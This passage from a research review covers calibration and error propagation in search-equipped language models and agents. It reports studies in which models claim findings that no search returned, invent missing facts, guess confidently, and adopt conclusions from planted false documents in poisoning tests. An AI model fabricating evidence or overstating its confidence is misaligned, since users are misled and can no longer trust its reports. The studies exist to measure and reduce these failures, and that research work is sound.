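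Search-R1, a small model trained to use search and rewarded only for correct answers, almost never abstained. In 72% of its wrong answers after a search returned a refusal, its reasoning described a finding that was not in its search results. In one run, after four searches in a row returned refusals, it wrote that it had "found out" that Polonius was the father of Laertes. This is true in *Hamlet*, but no search had returned it.

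In these tests, the tool could refuse exactly when the answer was missing, because the researchers had deleted the answers themselves. A real tool would have to judge from the results whether the answer was there. For the small model Qwen3-8B, a simple detector that used the search engine's relevance scores refused in only 16% of the unanswerable Google questions and 37% of the unanswerable two-step questions. A language model that judged each passage raised these rates to 61% and 71%, but it also refused at least once in 28% of the answerable Google questions and 36% of the answerable two-step questions. With this judge, Haiku's accuracy on answerable two-step questions fell from 54.0% to 45.3%.

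## Why models stay confident when the evidence is weak

A wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a warning that it may be wrong. If an assistant finds one doubtful page on the Tarnholt Bridge and gives 1931 with 40% confidence, the reader knows to check. More often, the answer comes with 90% confidence or no sign of doubt. One likely reason is that search results rarely indicate that the search has failed. Another is that training seldom rewards expressing doubt.

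### Three measures of overconfidence

Researchers usually ask a model to state a confidence between 0% and 100% with each answer. They sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average of these gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b) \bigr|$$

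Here *N* is the number of answers, *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number in bin *b*, acc(*b*) is the share of those that are right, and conf(*b*) is their average confidence.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 60 of them are right. All the answers fall in one bin, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the difference between 90% and 60%, or 0.30. If the model had stated 60% every time, the ECE would be zero, but readers still couldn't tell which answers to trust.

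The *Brier score* takes this into account. If *q<sub>i</sub>* is the confidence in answer *i*, and *c<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the score is

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (q_i - c_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The model in the example scores 0.33 at 90% confidence and 0.24 at 60%. Suppose it instead gives 80% confidence to 50 answers, 40 of them right, and 40% confidence to the other 50, 20 of them right. The ECE is still zero, but the Brier score improves to 0.20 because the model's confidence now partly separates right answers from wrong ones.

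A simpler measure is a model's mean confidence on its wrong answers. This is 90% in the first case and 50% in the last, even though the last model is perfectly calibrated, so the measure doesn't show on its own whether a model is well calibrated. It is useful for comparing versions of a model on the same questions.

### Search tools and code tools

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *The Confidence Dichotomy* to compare the effects of two kinds of tool. They gave Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, factual questions with a search tool and mathematics problems with a tool that runs code. They tested the model without a tool, with a tool that the prompt explained, and with a tool after reinforcement learning, a form of training that here rewarded right answers. Natural Questions contains questions that people typed into Google.

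Each cell below shows the share of right answers, then the model's mean confidence in its wrong answers. Xuan and colleagues calculated confidence only from questions that the model got wrong in all three settings, so that the figures would be comparable.

| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool explained in prompt | Tool after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 15.5%, 0.879 | 34.3%, 0.901 | 43.1%, 0.948 |
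| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7%, 0.859 | 22.4%, 0.911 | 27.4%, 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | Code | 12.2%, 0.968 | 4.4%, 0.915 | 18.2%, 0.868 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4%, 0.971 | 48.6%, 0.913 | 77.0%, 0.890 |

With search, the model gave more right answers but was more confident when it was wrong. With code, its confidence in wrong answers fell. After training, both changes in confidence were statistically significant compared with using no tool.

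Xuan and colleagues attribute the contrast to feedback. Faulty code often stops with an error message, whereas a search usually returns something whether or not it helps. They suggest that the model then treats having searched as having checked the answer, and wrongly treats words shared by the question and a page as evidence. They did not test this explanation, but it fits Sethi and colleagues' finding that a model handles a failed tool call much better when the tool returns an error.

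The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the task, because the search questions were about facts and the code questions were about mathematics. Confidence in wrong mathematical answers also started at about 0.97, so it had little room to rise.

A model can become more confident in its wrong answers and still be better calibrated overall. On Natural Questions, the model without search was right 15.5% of the time. If it was about as confident in all its answers as in those wrong ones, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 72 points. After search training, its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.528, or about 53 points. The overall gap probably shrank because accuracy rose more than confidence did. On HotpotQA, the same calculation gives a gap of 67 points before search training and 70 after, so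 search brought no such benefit there.

Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to state its confidence as a number, then measured its accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) with and without a retrieved document. Both were higher with the document. So retrieval can make calibration worse overall, but it doesn't always. Both studies used small models, and Xuan and colleagues note that they don't know how the effect changes with model size.

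### Calibration on hard search questions

BrowseComp, a 2025 collection of hard web-search questions, and several later collections modelled on it require models to state their confidence. Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) wrote 289 such questions for the Chinese web in *BrowseComp-ZH*. DeepSeek-R1's calibration error rose from 59 points when it answered from memory to 65 points with search, and they report the same trend on BrowseComp.

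This looks like the pattern that Xuan and colleagues found, but DeepSeek-R1's accuracy also dropped, from 23.2% to 7.6%. If the model was overconfident in every confidence bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, or about 82% without search and 73% with it. DeepSeek-R1 apparently became less confident with search, but its confidence fell less than its accuracy did. Search doesn't have to produce severe overconfidence. In the same test, OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches repeatedly, was right 42.9% of the time with a calibration error of only 9 points.

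Two question sets from June 2026 have results for newer models. *LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions built from links between Wikipedia pages. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) has 300 questions about Korea, written and checked by native Korean speakers. The last column below is only an estimate because it uses the same sum of accuracy and calibration error.

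| Collection | Model | Correct | Calibration error (points) | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoHoSearch | GPT-5.5 | 34.7% | 48 | 83% |
| LoHoSearch | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16.0% | 35 | 51% |
| LoHoSearch | Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6% | 31 | 47% |
| LoHoSearch | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.3% | 72 | 85% |
| K-BrowseComp | GPT-5.5 | 45.7% | 32 | 78% |
| K-BrowseComp | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.0% | 18 | 48% |

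Average confidence seems to depend more on the model than on how hard the questions are. Claude and Gemini were right about equally often on LoHoSearch, but Gemini's implied confidence was almost twice Claude's. DeepSeek's accuracy on LoHoSearch was about half its accuracy on K-BrowseComp, yet its implied confidence was nearly the same on both.

These errors are probably larger than they would be in everyday use. Zhao and colleagues removed questions that an earlier search agent could reliably answer, and a model with its usual level of confidence will look badly overconfident on the harder questions that remain. They also warn that the confidence field was missing from some models' output, which adds noise. The figures show that current search agents are overconfident, but they don't show whether search is the cause, because neither collection compares the same model with and without search.

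A model's stated confidence can be far too high and still help to rank its answers. *BrowseConf* (2025) found that when models answered BrowseComp questions with 90% to 94% confidence, even the most accurate, DeepSeek-V3.1, was right only 53% of the time. But accuracy was close to zero for answers below 70% confidence and more than double the overall average for those above 95%. Zhao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash answer each LoHoSearch question 16 times and kept the answer with the highest stated confidence. This raised accuracy from 9.3% for a single attempt to 24.6%.

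### Confidence when documents bury the answer

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, compared good and poor evidence more directly by having six leading models answer 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. In one condition, the models could search only the documents that contained the answer. In the other, those documents were mixed with many irrelevant ones.

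Adding the irrelevant documents reduced accuracy for all six models. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was about 98% for nearly every answer, with or without them, and about 82% of those answers were right. Claude Fable 5 was much better calibrated. Among its answers at 90% confidence or above, the gap between confidence and accuracy was close to zero with only the useful documents and 4.6 percentage points with the irrelevant ones added.

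When the models also had to search the irrelevant documents, they gave at least 80% confidence to 72% of their wrong answers. That share fell to about 50% when Sánchez provisionally rescored the answers, because the original grading software had rejected correct answers in unexpected formats, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". This grading error probably also exaggerates GPT-5.6 Sol's overconfidence. The exact gaps are uncertain because there were only 41 questions, but the difference between the two models suggests that a model can be well calibrated when searching documents.

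### Numbers and hedges

A model may express doubt better in words than in numbers. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports a test of one model in situations that called for uncertainty. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it could answer in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to choose a number from a scale. Most of the studies in this section require the model to give a number, so they may overstate how certain it would sound in ordinary conversation.

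A model's unprompted wording isn't a reliable guide to whether its answer is right, either. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of wrong answers in its tests contained no hedge. Models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%), but a reader who relied on this would do little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.56, where 0.5 is chance). Hedges were no more reliable when the question left out necessary information, and only 5.7% of answers to such questions stated an assumption or pointed out the gap before answering.

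### Contradictory and irrelevant passages

In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how particular kinds of retrieved text affect stated confidence. They first gave ordinary search results to four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Every model's expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, averaged above 0.4 across four sets of questions.

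They then gave two of the models a passage with the right answer, either alone or with two unhelpful passages. When the added passages supported a wrong answer, expected calibration error (ECE) rose by an average of 31.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 35.1% for a DeepSeek model of the same size. The contradiction should have made the models less sure, but they picked one answer and their average confidence barely changed.

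Irrelevant passages raised average confidence, although they added no evidence. So did passages on a related subject that lacked the answer. Stated confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. In the bridge example, a model that is 85% confident after reading a page that gives 1934 might stay at 85% after a second page gives 1931. If the second page were about painting the railings instead, the model's confidence might rise to 90%.

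Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra text itself makes models falsely certain. This would fit the feedback explanation, since a longer list of results can look like a more successful search. However, a language model wrote the unhelpful passages for this test, and they may fit each type more neatly than real search results would.

### Why guessing pays

Training may also discourage models from expressing doubt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of scoring models rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is better whenever it has any chance of being right.

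Kalai and colleagues compare two hypothetical models that know the same things, but one admits uncertainty while the other always guesses. The guessing model will score higher on most benchmarks, so developers who use those scores to train models will favor it. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

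A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. The average score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is positive only if *p*, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the threshold *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. With a 70% chance it loses 0.2 points on average, so it should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining both earn zero on average.

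Kalai and colleagues intend their argument to cover models that search. A successful search raises *p*, but when the results lack the answer, ordinary scoring still rewards guessing. If the bridge could have opened in any of 20 years, a random guess earns 0.05 points on average. With *t* = 0.75, the same guess would lose 2.8 points on average.

The argument explains guessing better than overstated confidence. A model could answer 1931, add that it is only 5% sure, and score just as well as if it had claimed 99%. Since this scoring neither rewards nor discourages false confidence, something else in training may push the numbers up. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of the inflation to a small set of network components that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct. Adjusting only the ten most important ones greatly improved calibration. The paper also cites earlier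 evidence that training on human preferences can increase overconfidence. But it examined only models that had already had such training, so its experiments can't show when the components began inflating confidence.

### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

If rewards for right answers encourage guessing, models trained heavily on such rewards should abstain less. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for this. It contains 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions with no definite answer. Some rest on a false premise, and others omit a necessary fact. For example, a question might give a drug's dose per kilogram and ask how much to give a dog, without stating the dog's weight.

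Reasoning models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In a comparison of two such models with the ordinary models they were adapted from, abstention on unanswerable questions was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. It fell even in mathematics and science, where the reasoning training had improved accuracy. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. Sometimes they invented the missing information and then calculated from it.

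Letting one of these models, s1.1, reason for longer made it more accurate, but it got no better at abstaining on one set of mathematics problems and got worse at it on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed, so longer reasoning doesn't always have this effect.

A second comparison comes closer to testing the incentive argument. Kirichenko and colleagues compared versions of an open model, Tülu 3, saved after each stage of training. The final stage rewarded answers that software could check, mainly in mathematics, and the model abstained less often after it. That drop is what we would expect if rewarding right answers teaches a model to guess, though the final stage may also have differed from earlier ones in other ways.

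These results seem to conflict with those of Kaynar and colleagues, whose agents fabricated more answers when they had to act without written reasoning, but the tasks were different. Reasoning can help an agent with a broken tool find another route, but it can't supply a missing fact such as a dog's weight. AbstentionBench also tested models from 2024 and 2025, and the language model it used to identify abstentions agreed with people only 88% of the time. The benchmark's results are better evidence about a side effect of one kind of training than about how often current assistants guess.

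### Rewards for honest confidence

If training rewards cause part of the problem, better rewards should help. Xuan and colleagues trained search agents with rewards that depend on stated confidence as well as correctness. The first adapts the Brier score. If *q* is the stated confidence and *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R_1 = c - \lambda (q - c)^2$$

where *λ* sets how much calibration matters. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right earns the most, on average, by stating *q* = *p*.

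With *λ* = 1, however, an answer given with zero confidence earns no reward, whether it is right or wrong. A model that states its true chance of success, *p*, earns *p*² on average. Improving that chance from 10% to 20% on a hard question raises the average reward by only 0.03, compared with 0.10 under ordinary scoring. The model may therefore learn to give wrong answers with very low confidence instead of finding right ones.

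Their second reward keeps right and wrong answers apart:

$$R_2 = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1 \left(1 - (1-q)^2\right) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta_2 \, q^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A right answer now scores at least 1 and a wrong answer at most 0, whatever confidence the model states. The positive constants *β*<sub>1</sub> and *β*<sub>2</sub> set the strength of the two confidence terms. They need to be equal for a model to score highest on average by stating its actual chance of being right. If *β*<sub>1</sub> were twice *β*<sub>2</sub>, a model with a 60% chance of being right would do best by stating 75%.

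The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B on two sets of questions. The model trained on questions from the first set but not the second, a checked version of SimpleQA. For both sets, it searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

| Reward in training | Natural Questions: correct | ECE | SimpleQA: correct | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 34.8% | 0.610 |
| Brier, *λ* = 1 | 22.3% | 0.091 | 21.2% | 0.027 |
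| Brier, *λ* = 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.307 | 35.8% | 0.203 |
| Right and wrong kept apart | 45.5% | 0.303 | 36.6% | 0.192 |

The full Brier reward nearly eliminated calibration error on SimpleQA, but the model gave far fewer correct answers. The second reward cut the error by 68% without reducing accuracy. The second reward was only slightly better than the weaker Brier reward here, although its advantage was larger in a 7-billion-parameter model. Even after this training, the 3-billion-parameter model's confidence differed from its accuracy by 30 points on Natural Questions.

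Better search can reduce overconfidence as much as a better reward can. With live web search instead of the old copy of Wikipedia, the model trained only for right answers answered 76.2% of SimpleQA questions correctly. Even if it claimed to be certain every time, its average confidence could then exceed its accuracy by at most 24 points. With the old Wikipedia, its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, had been 61 points.

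NOVA trains models to judge the passages before stating a confidence. Liu and colleagues had each model produce several responses to HotpotQA questions with mixed passages. In each response, the model judged whether each passage could answer the question and whether the passages agreed, then gave an answer and a confidence. The researchers kept responses with correct judgements and a confidence close to the actual result, then trained the model on about 2,000 of them.

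NOVA lowered average ECE by 10.9 points across the four models, and three of the four kept or improved their accuracy. Training on the answers and confidence figures alone helped less, and it made both DeepSeek models worse, so the written judgements seem to matter. But average ECE after NOVA was still between 0.26 and 0.34, above the 0.25 that Liu and colleagues cite as the limit for satisfactory calibration.

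Jang and colleagues train a separate predictor instead of relying on the model's stated confidence. The predictor takes the query and a retrieved document and estimates how likely a user is to reach the right decision with that document's help. The system can then choose the document with the highest estimate and show that estimate to the user. This improved accuracy and calibration in their tests, though they used a language model to play the part of the user.

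NOVA's rule for passages that contradict one another is harder to defend. It requires the model to rely on its memory and state the confidence it would have had without the passages. A model with no memory of the Tarnholt Bridge's opening would report low confidence even if the builder's records gave 1934 and one careless travel site gave 1931. The rule prevents false certainty, but it also discards good evidence, which may be the only evidence available for events after the model's training.

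## How errors arise when an agent runs its own searches

When an agent searches repeatedly, an early mistake can grow because it can shape the next query, stay in the agent's notes and lead the agent to stop searching. For example, if the first snippet wrongly dates the Tarnholt Bridge to 1931, the agent may search for that year, find a page that mentions work on the bridge in 1931, and stop. Repeated searching can also correct mistakes that a single search would leave in place. In this example, one more search might have found a newspaper report from 1934.

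### Where the next query comes from

Agents often search for something they have already guessed. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced the key information in each query to where it first appeared. It used BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the hard question set BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, so it was known which documents supported each answer. For every model, more than half of the queries relied on information from the model's own reasoning rather than from a search result, and the share passed 60% late in the search. When a search returned supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time.

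Guessing an answer and then searching to check it is sensible, but it works badly when the search can't confirm a right guess. In one experiment, every document that supported the right answer was deleted, and six models had four attempts at each question. On average, they got at least one attempt right on 6.2% of questions, compared with 26.1% without a search tool. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. This score counts abstentions as failures, so some of the fall may come from models declining to give a guess they found no support for.

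The researchers also wrote 335 new questions about obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without search, every model answered fewer than 2% of them. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about the same effort for both sets. High scores on older questions therefore partly measure what a model remembers.

An agent that starts with the wrong bridge (the intermediate entity that links a question to its answer) and keeps narrowing its query may never see a page about the right one. In *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), which covers more than 14 million search requests, agents mostly narrowed a query or moved to a nearby aspect of the subject, and they broadened it in under 11% of moves. Near-repeats of a query returned about 78% of the same documents, so they added little evidence. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) reports that agents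 alternate between rewriting a query heavily and resubmitting an earlier one.

### Starting points that are hard to leave

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested how much an agent's starting point affects its answer. They built small collections of short documents about invented people and events, so that no model could answer from memory. They then gave each model the same question twice and changed one thing:

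- **Order.** The first results included one document for the right name and one for a wrong name. Only their order changed.
- **Dead end.** The agent's history already contained ten search steps along a trail that led nowhere. For comparison, another history contained ten equally long steps through irrelevant documents.
- **Wrong guess.** The user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it.

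The table gives the harm in percentage points. A negative figure means a slight improvement, and none of the negative figures is statistically significant.

| Model | Order: more wrong answers | Dead end: fewer switches to a useful trail | Wrong guess: lower accuracy | Wrong guess: less contrary evidence found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 6.7 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 8.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
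| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 15.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 3.6 | 43.5 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 5.0 | 42.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 63.5 | 34.0 | 9.5 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 17.4 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.5 |

A wrong guess hurt the two GPT models mainly because their searches stopped returning the evidence against it. Luna often included the guessed name in its queries, and the keyword search then favored documents containing that name. A search engine that matches meaning might reduce this effect. Haiku and GLM-5 opened the evidence against the guess about as often as before but still gave more wrong answers, so better queries alone wouldn't have helped them.

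The effect of order is less alarming given how little of the evidence the agent can read. In Xiao and Yu's example, three documents support the right name and two support the wrong one, but the agent has only three tool calls. After one search and two opened documents, it has read one document supporting each name. When Xiao and Yu supplied all the evidence at once, they detected no order effect in nine of the ten models they tested, probably because the models could see which name had more support. GLM-5's effect is small partly because it declined to choose a name in 89% of these runs, compared with 3% for Opus 5.

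Qwen3-Next found a useful trail in every run when the prompt contained no earlier steps, in 87% of runs when it contained irrelevant ones, and in 23.5% when the earlier steps had led to a dead end. The content of the steps therefore mattered far more than their length. Attributing them to the agent rather than to a previous assistant made no detectable difference.

### Mistakes carried forward in notes

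Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, tried to count how often one mistake leads to another. They studied six deep research agents, which are search agents that write long reports. They split each run into single claims and single planned actions, checked the claims against the retrieved pages, and marked every action that built on an earlier unsupported claim. The propagation rate is

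$$H_P = \frac{\text{actions built on an earlier hallucination}}{\text{all planned actions}}$$

For the five agents with usable plans, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.8%. Unsupported claims were much more common. Between 10% and 15% of claims had no support in any retrieved page, and another 7% to 21% cited a page that didn't support them.

Zhan and colleagues nevertheless name propagation as one of the main causes of failure. Both can be true, because one bad action can do a lot of damage. If an agent identifies the wrong engineer in its second step, everything it then learns about that engineer's teacher is useless. Zhan and colleagues also chose or wrote the tasks to provoke hallucinations, so the rates don't describe ordinary use.

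Agents also recover from many mistakes. Yu and colleagues checked each step MiroThinker-30B took for technical errors, such as using a search tool to open a web address. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 72% of its steps contained such an error, yet it answered 63% of the questions correctly. But a failed tool call is easier to notice than a false statement on a well-written page.

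### One false document among true records

*DRNOISE* (2026) uses 100 tasks to test whether an agent keeps checking after it finds a ready-made answer. One task asks which supplier had a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No true document states the answer. The agent has to combine a vendor directory, certificate dates and shipment records to identify the supplier, Brindle Components. Payment records and gate logs provide a second way to reach the same answer.

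The researchers ran every task in two versions. The second added one document, a short trade review that names Orison Fabrication as the supplier that met both conditions, and kept all the true records. The agent could search up to 100 times, and each search returned extracts from five documents. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Solved tasks that switched to the false answer |
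|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

The last column covers only tasks that the model solved without the false document, so a simple lack of ability doesn't explain these failures. Qwen3-32B solved few tasks even without that document, so its small drop in accuracy isn't evidence that it resists false documents.

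The problem also occurred in a second agent program, MiroFlow, which uses a main agent and a sub-agent. GPT-5.4's accuracy there fell from 70.0% to 22.0%. The fall was smaller than in the main test, but MiroFlow ran only once and under different limits, so it's hard to say whether its design helped.

In all 100 tasks with the false document, GPT-5.4 retrieved that document and at least one true record. But it searched 4.5 times on average, compared with 7.1 without the false document, and it retrieved a complete trail in 16 tasks, compared with 45. This suggests that the false document's ready-made answer led it to stop searching early.

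Stopping early explains only some failures. In one of three failed runs examined closely, GPT-5.4 stopped after two searches, before it had retrieved enough records to settle the question. In another, it searched nine times and retrieved both the records showing that the supplier in the false document had made a delivery 36 minutes late and the records identifying the right supplier, but it still named the wrong one. The three runs were hand-picked, so they can't show how common each kind of failure is.

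### What helped GPT-5.4 find the right answer

The researchers then changed one part of the test at a time. They compared each result with a single run in which GPT-5.4 solved 12 of the 100 tasks with the false document present.

| Change | Tasks solved with the false document present |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| The false claim is in an anonymous, hedged forum post | 35 |
| The false claim is in an official audit report | 12 |
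| The prompt asks the agent to verify its answer | 28 |
| The prompt warns against relying on summaries | 67 |
| The prompt requires two supporting records | 64 |
| A true report that states the right answer replaces one trail | 63 |
| All the records are in the input, with no search | 91 |

The last row shows that GPT-5.4 could usually tell the false document was wrong when it was given all the records. Most of its failures therefore depended on having to search, but this version removed the whole search loop, so it can't isolate the effect of stopping early.

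The general request to verify helped only a little. The two stronger prompts worked much better, but they also described the trap by telling the agent to distrust summaries and rely on individual records. A developer who doesn't know what kind of false page an agent will encounter can't write a warning that precise. On the open web, requiring two original records could also make an agent reject good answers, because many correct pages summarize records that aren't online.

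### A model of stopping

The researchers explain the risk of stopping early with a simple probability model. Suppose an agent has read a false claim and needs *m* more pieces of evidence to refute it. Before each search, it stops with probability *s* and accepts the claim. If every further search supplies the next piece, the agent collects them all with probability (1 − *s*)<sup>*m*</sup>. The probability of a false answer is therefore

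$$P(\text{false answer}) = 1 - (1-s)^m$$

With *s* = 0.2 and *m* = 3, this is 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%, so an agent that continues searching four times out of five still gives the false answer about half the time. Raising the search limit doesn't help, because the agent stops by choice. Halving *s* to 0.1 lowers the risk to 27%.

Real searches often return nothing useful. If each search supplies the next piece only with probability *p*, and the agent may search as often as it likes, it refutes the claim with probability

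$$\left(\frac{(1-s)\,p}{s + (1-s)\,p}\right)^{m}$$

With *p* = 0.5 and the same *s* and *m*, this comes to 30%, so the risk of a false answer rises to 70%. The risk rises because every wasted search gives the agent another chance to stop.

Both results assume that an agent that has the refutation will use it, but the nine-search run shows that it may not. If an agent in the first example ignored a complete refutation 20% of the time, its risk would rise from 49% to 59%.

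The model shows how an agent could solve every task without the false document and still fail half of them with it. But the researchers didn't estimate *s* or *m* from their data, and many values fit. For example, GPT-5.4's switching rate of 80% fits both *s* = 0.42 with three pieces of evidence and *s* = 0.28 with five. The chance of stopping probably also changes during a search.

### How closely the test resembles the web

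The tasks in *DRNOISE* make the false answer unusually easy to find and the true one unusually hard. For most everyday questions, several web pages state the right answer outright. Adding one such page raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 63, so the worst scores apply when only the false source states an answer outright. That can happen in checks on a company's finances or suppliers, where the right answer is spread across filings and records.

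The agents also couldn't rely on memory, since the facts were invented. Trusting a trade review can be reasonable, because such reviews usually summarize real records. The result is still worrying because the agents had the tools and the time to check but mostly didn't.

The practical effect depends on how often agents come across such pages, which this test doesn't measure. If, for example, 2% of a service's questions led to one, a 66-point drop in accuracy on those questions would lower overall accuracy by only about 1.3 points. The share could be much higher for a subject that someone has deliberately flooded with false pages.

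### Untrustworthy, irrelevant and false documents

A bad page can look unreliable, be irrelevant or contain false facts. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) separated these problems by replacing the search engine with a language model that wrote one document for each query. They set the share of documents with one good quality (a trustworthy appearance, relevance or correct facts) to 0%, 50% or 100%, while every document had the other two.

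Researchers tested 12 systems on 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus. Six used GPT-5-nano or GPT-5-mini, each at three levels of reasoning effort, and the other six used open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

Several of the small open systems ignored how a source looked. The untrustworthy documents kept the right facts but came from known fake or misleading sites and read like clickbait (one began, "OMG you won't believe how Debussy totally changed the game"). Search-R1, for example, answered 78% to 80% of questions correctly however the sources looked. Ignoring appearance did no harm here because the facts were right. When sources looked untrustworthy, GPT-5-mini at high effort more often kept looking for something better, and it reached the limit of 100 searches in 62.7% of runs, up from 32.0%.

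Irrelevant documents did more damage, raising Search-R1's wrong answers from 19.5% to 79.2%. The GPT systems mostly avoided wrong answers. At low reasoning effort they tended to abstain instead, and at high effort they tended to search until they reached the limit.

False documents on the right subject were harder for the agents to reject than irrelevant ones. SpiqaDR, another small search agent, abstained in 38.0% of runs with irrelevant documents but only 15.2% of runs with false ones. DR-Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter research agent, gave wrong answers in 33.8% of runs with irrelevant documents and 59.1% of runs with false ones.

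Some agents gave the right answer even when every document was false. GPT-5-mini at medium effort still answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly. It scored 65.5% without search, so it was almost certainly answering from memory. On BrowseComp-Plus, where its memory was of little use, it got hardly any answers right, either with false documents or without search. An agent can therefore score well on familiar questions while gaining nothing from its searches.

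The false documents in this test were also easy to spot for a model that knew the subject. One placed Debussy, who wrote around 1900, in the 17th century. *ClashEval* found with drug doses that models reject absurd errors more readily than plausible ones, so the 60% probably overstates how well a model's memory protects it against a believable false page.

Rousseau and colleagues also propose a score that separates refusals from wrong answers. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. An agent that abstains or runs out of searches gets 1 − *ρ*, where *ρ* is the product of the shares of documents that were trustworthy, relevant and factual. If half the documents are false and the rest are fine, abstaining scores 0.5. When one of these shares was 0%, GPT-5-mini at medium effort answered 43% of questions correctly and scored 0.88, while Search-R1 answered 35% correctly and scored 0.37. Their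 accuracy was similar, but Search-R1 usually gave a wrong answer when it failed. The score does not penalize wasted searches, so an agent that uses up 100 searches gets as much credit as one that quickly says it doesn't know.

Each search in this test returned a single document, so an agent never saw two conflicting pages side by side. Real search results would give it more chances to notice a contradiction.

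### False conclusions in research reports

An agent writing a long report has time to discard a false claim, but also to build on it. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) invented a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and had a language model write documents supporting it. For one task, they made up a new feature of the chemistry program Gaussian and claimed that it improved accuracy by at least 17.3% and that 92% of research groups had adopted it.

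They added these documents to the search results of two open research frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, and ran each framework with three models. A report counted as a failure only if it presented the false conclusion as its own. No reports failed without the added documents, while 54.7% failed with one. The table shows the results when they varied the documents.

| What changed | Reports that endorsed the false conclusion |
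|---|---|
| When the documents first appeared | First search: 40.5%; middle of the research: 44.2%; just before writing: 85.5% |
| Publisher's apparent authority | High: 61.0%; medium: 57.7%; low: 46.2% |
| Style | Research paper: 61.0%; blog: 53.0%; news: 44.0%; social media post: 37.5% |
| Place in the search results | Top: 66.2%; spread out: 65.5%; bottom: 64.5% |
| Number of documents | One: 54.7%; two: 59.5%; three: 61.0%; four: 60.3%; five: 58.3% |

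Timing mattered most. Documents that appeared just before writing came at the end of the last search, so the agent did no further research that could call them into question. Early documents could drop out as the agent gathered and condensed other material. A false claim that arrives late may also have more influence because it comes shortly before the report's text, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

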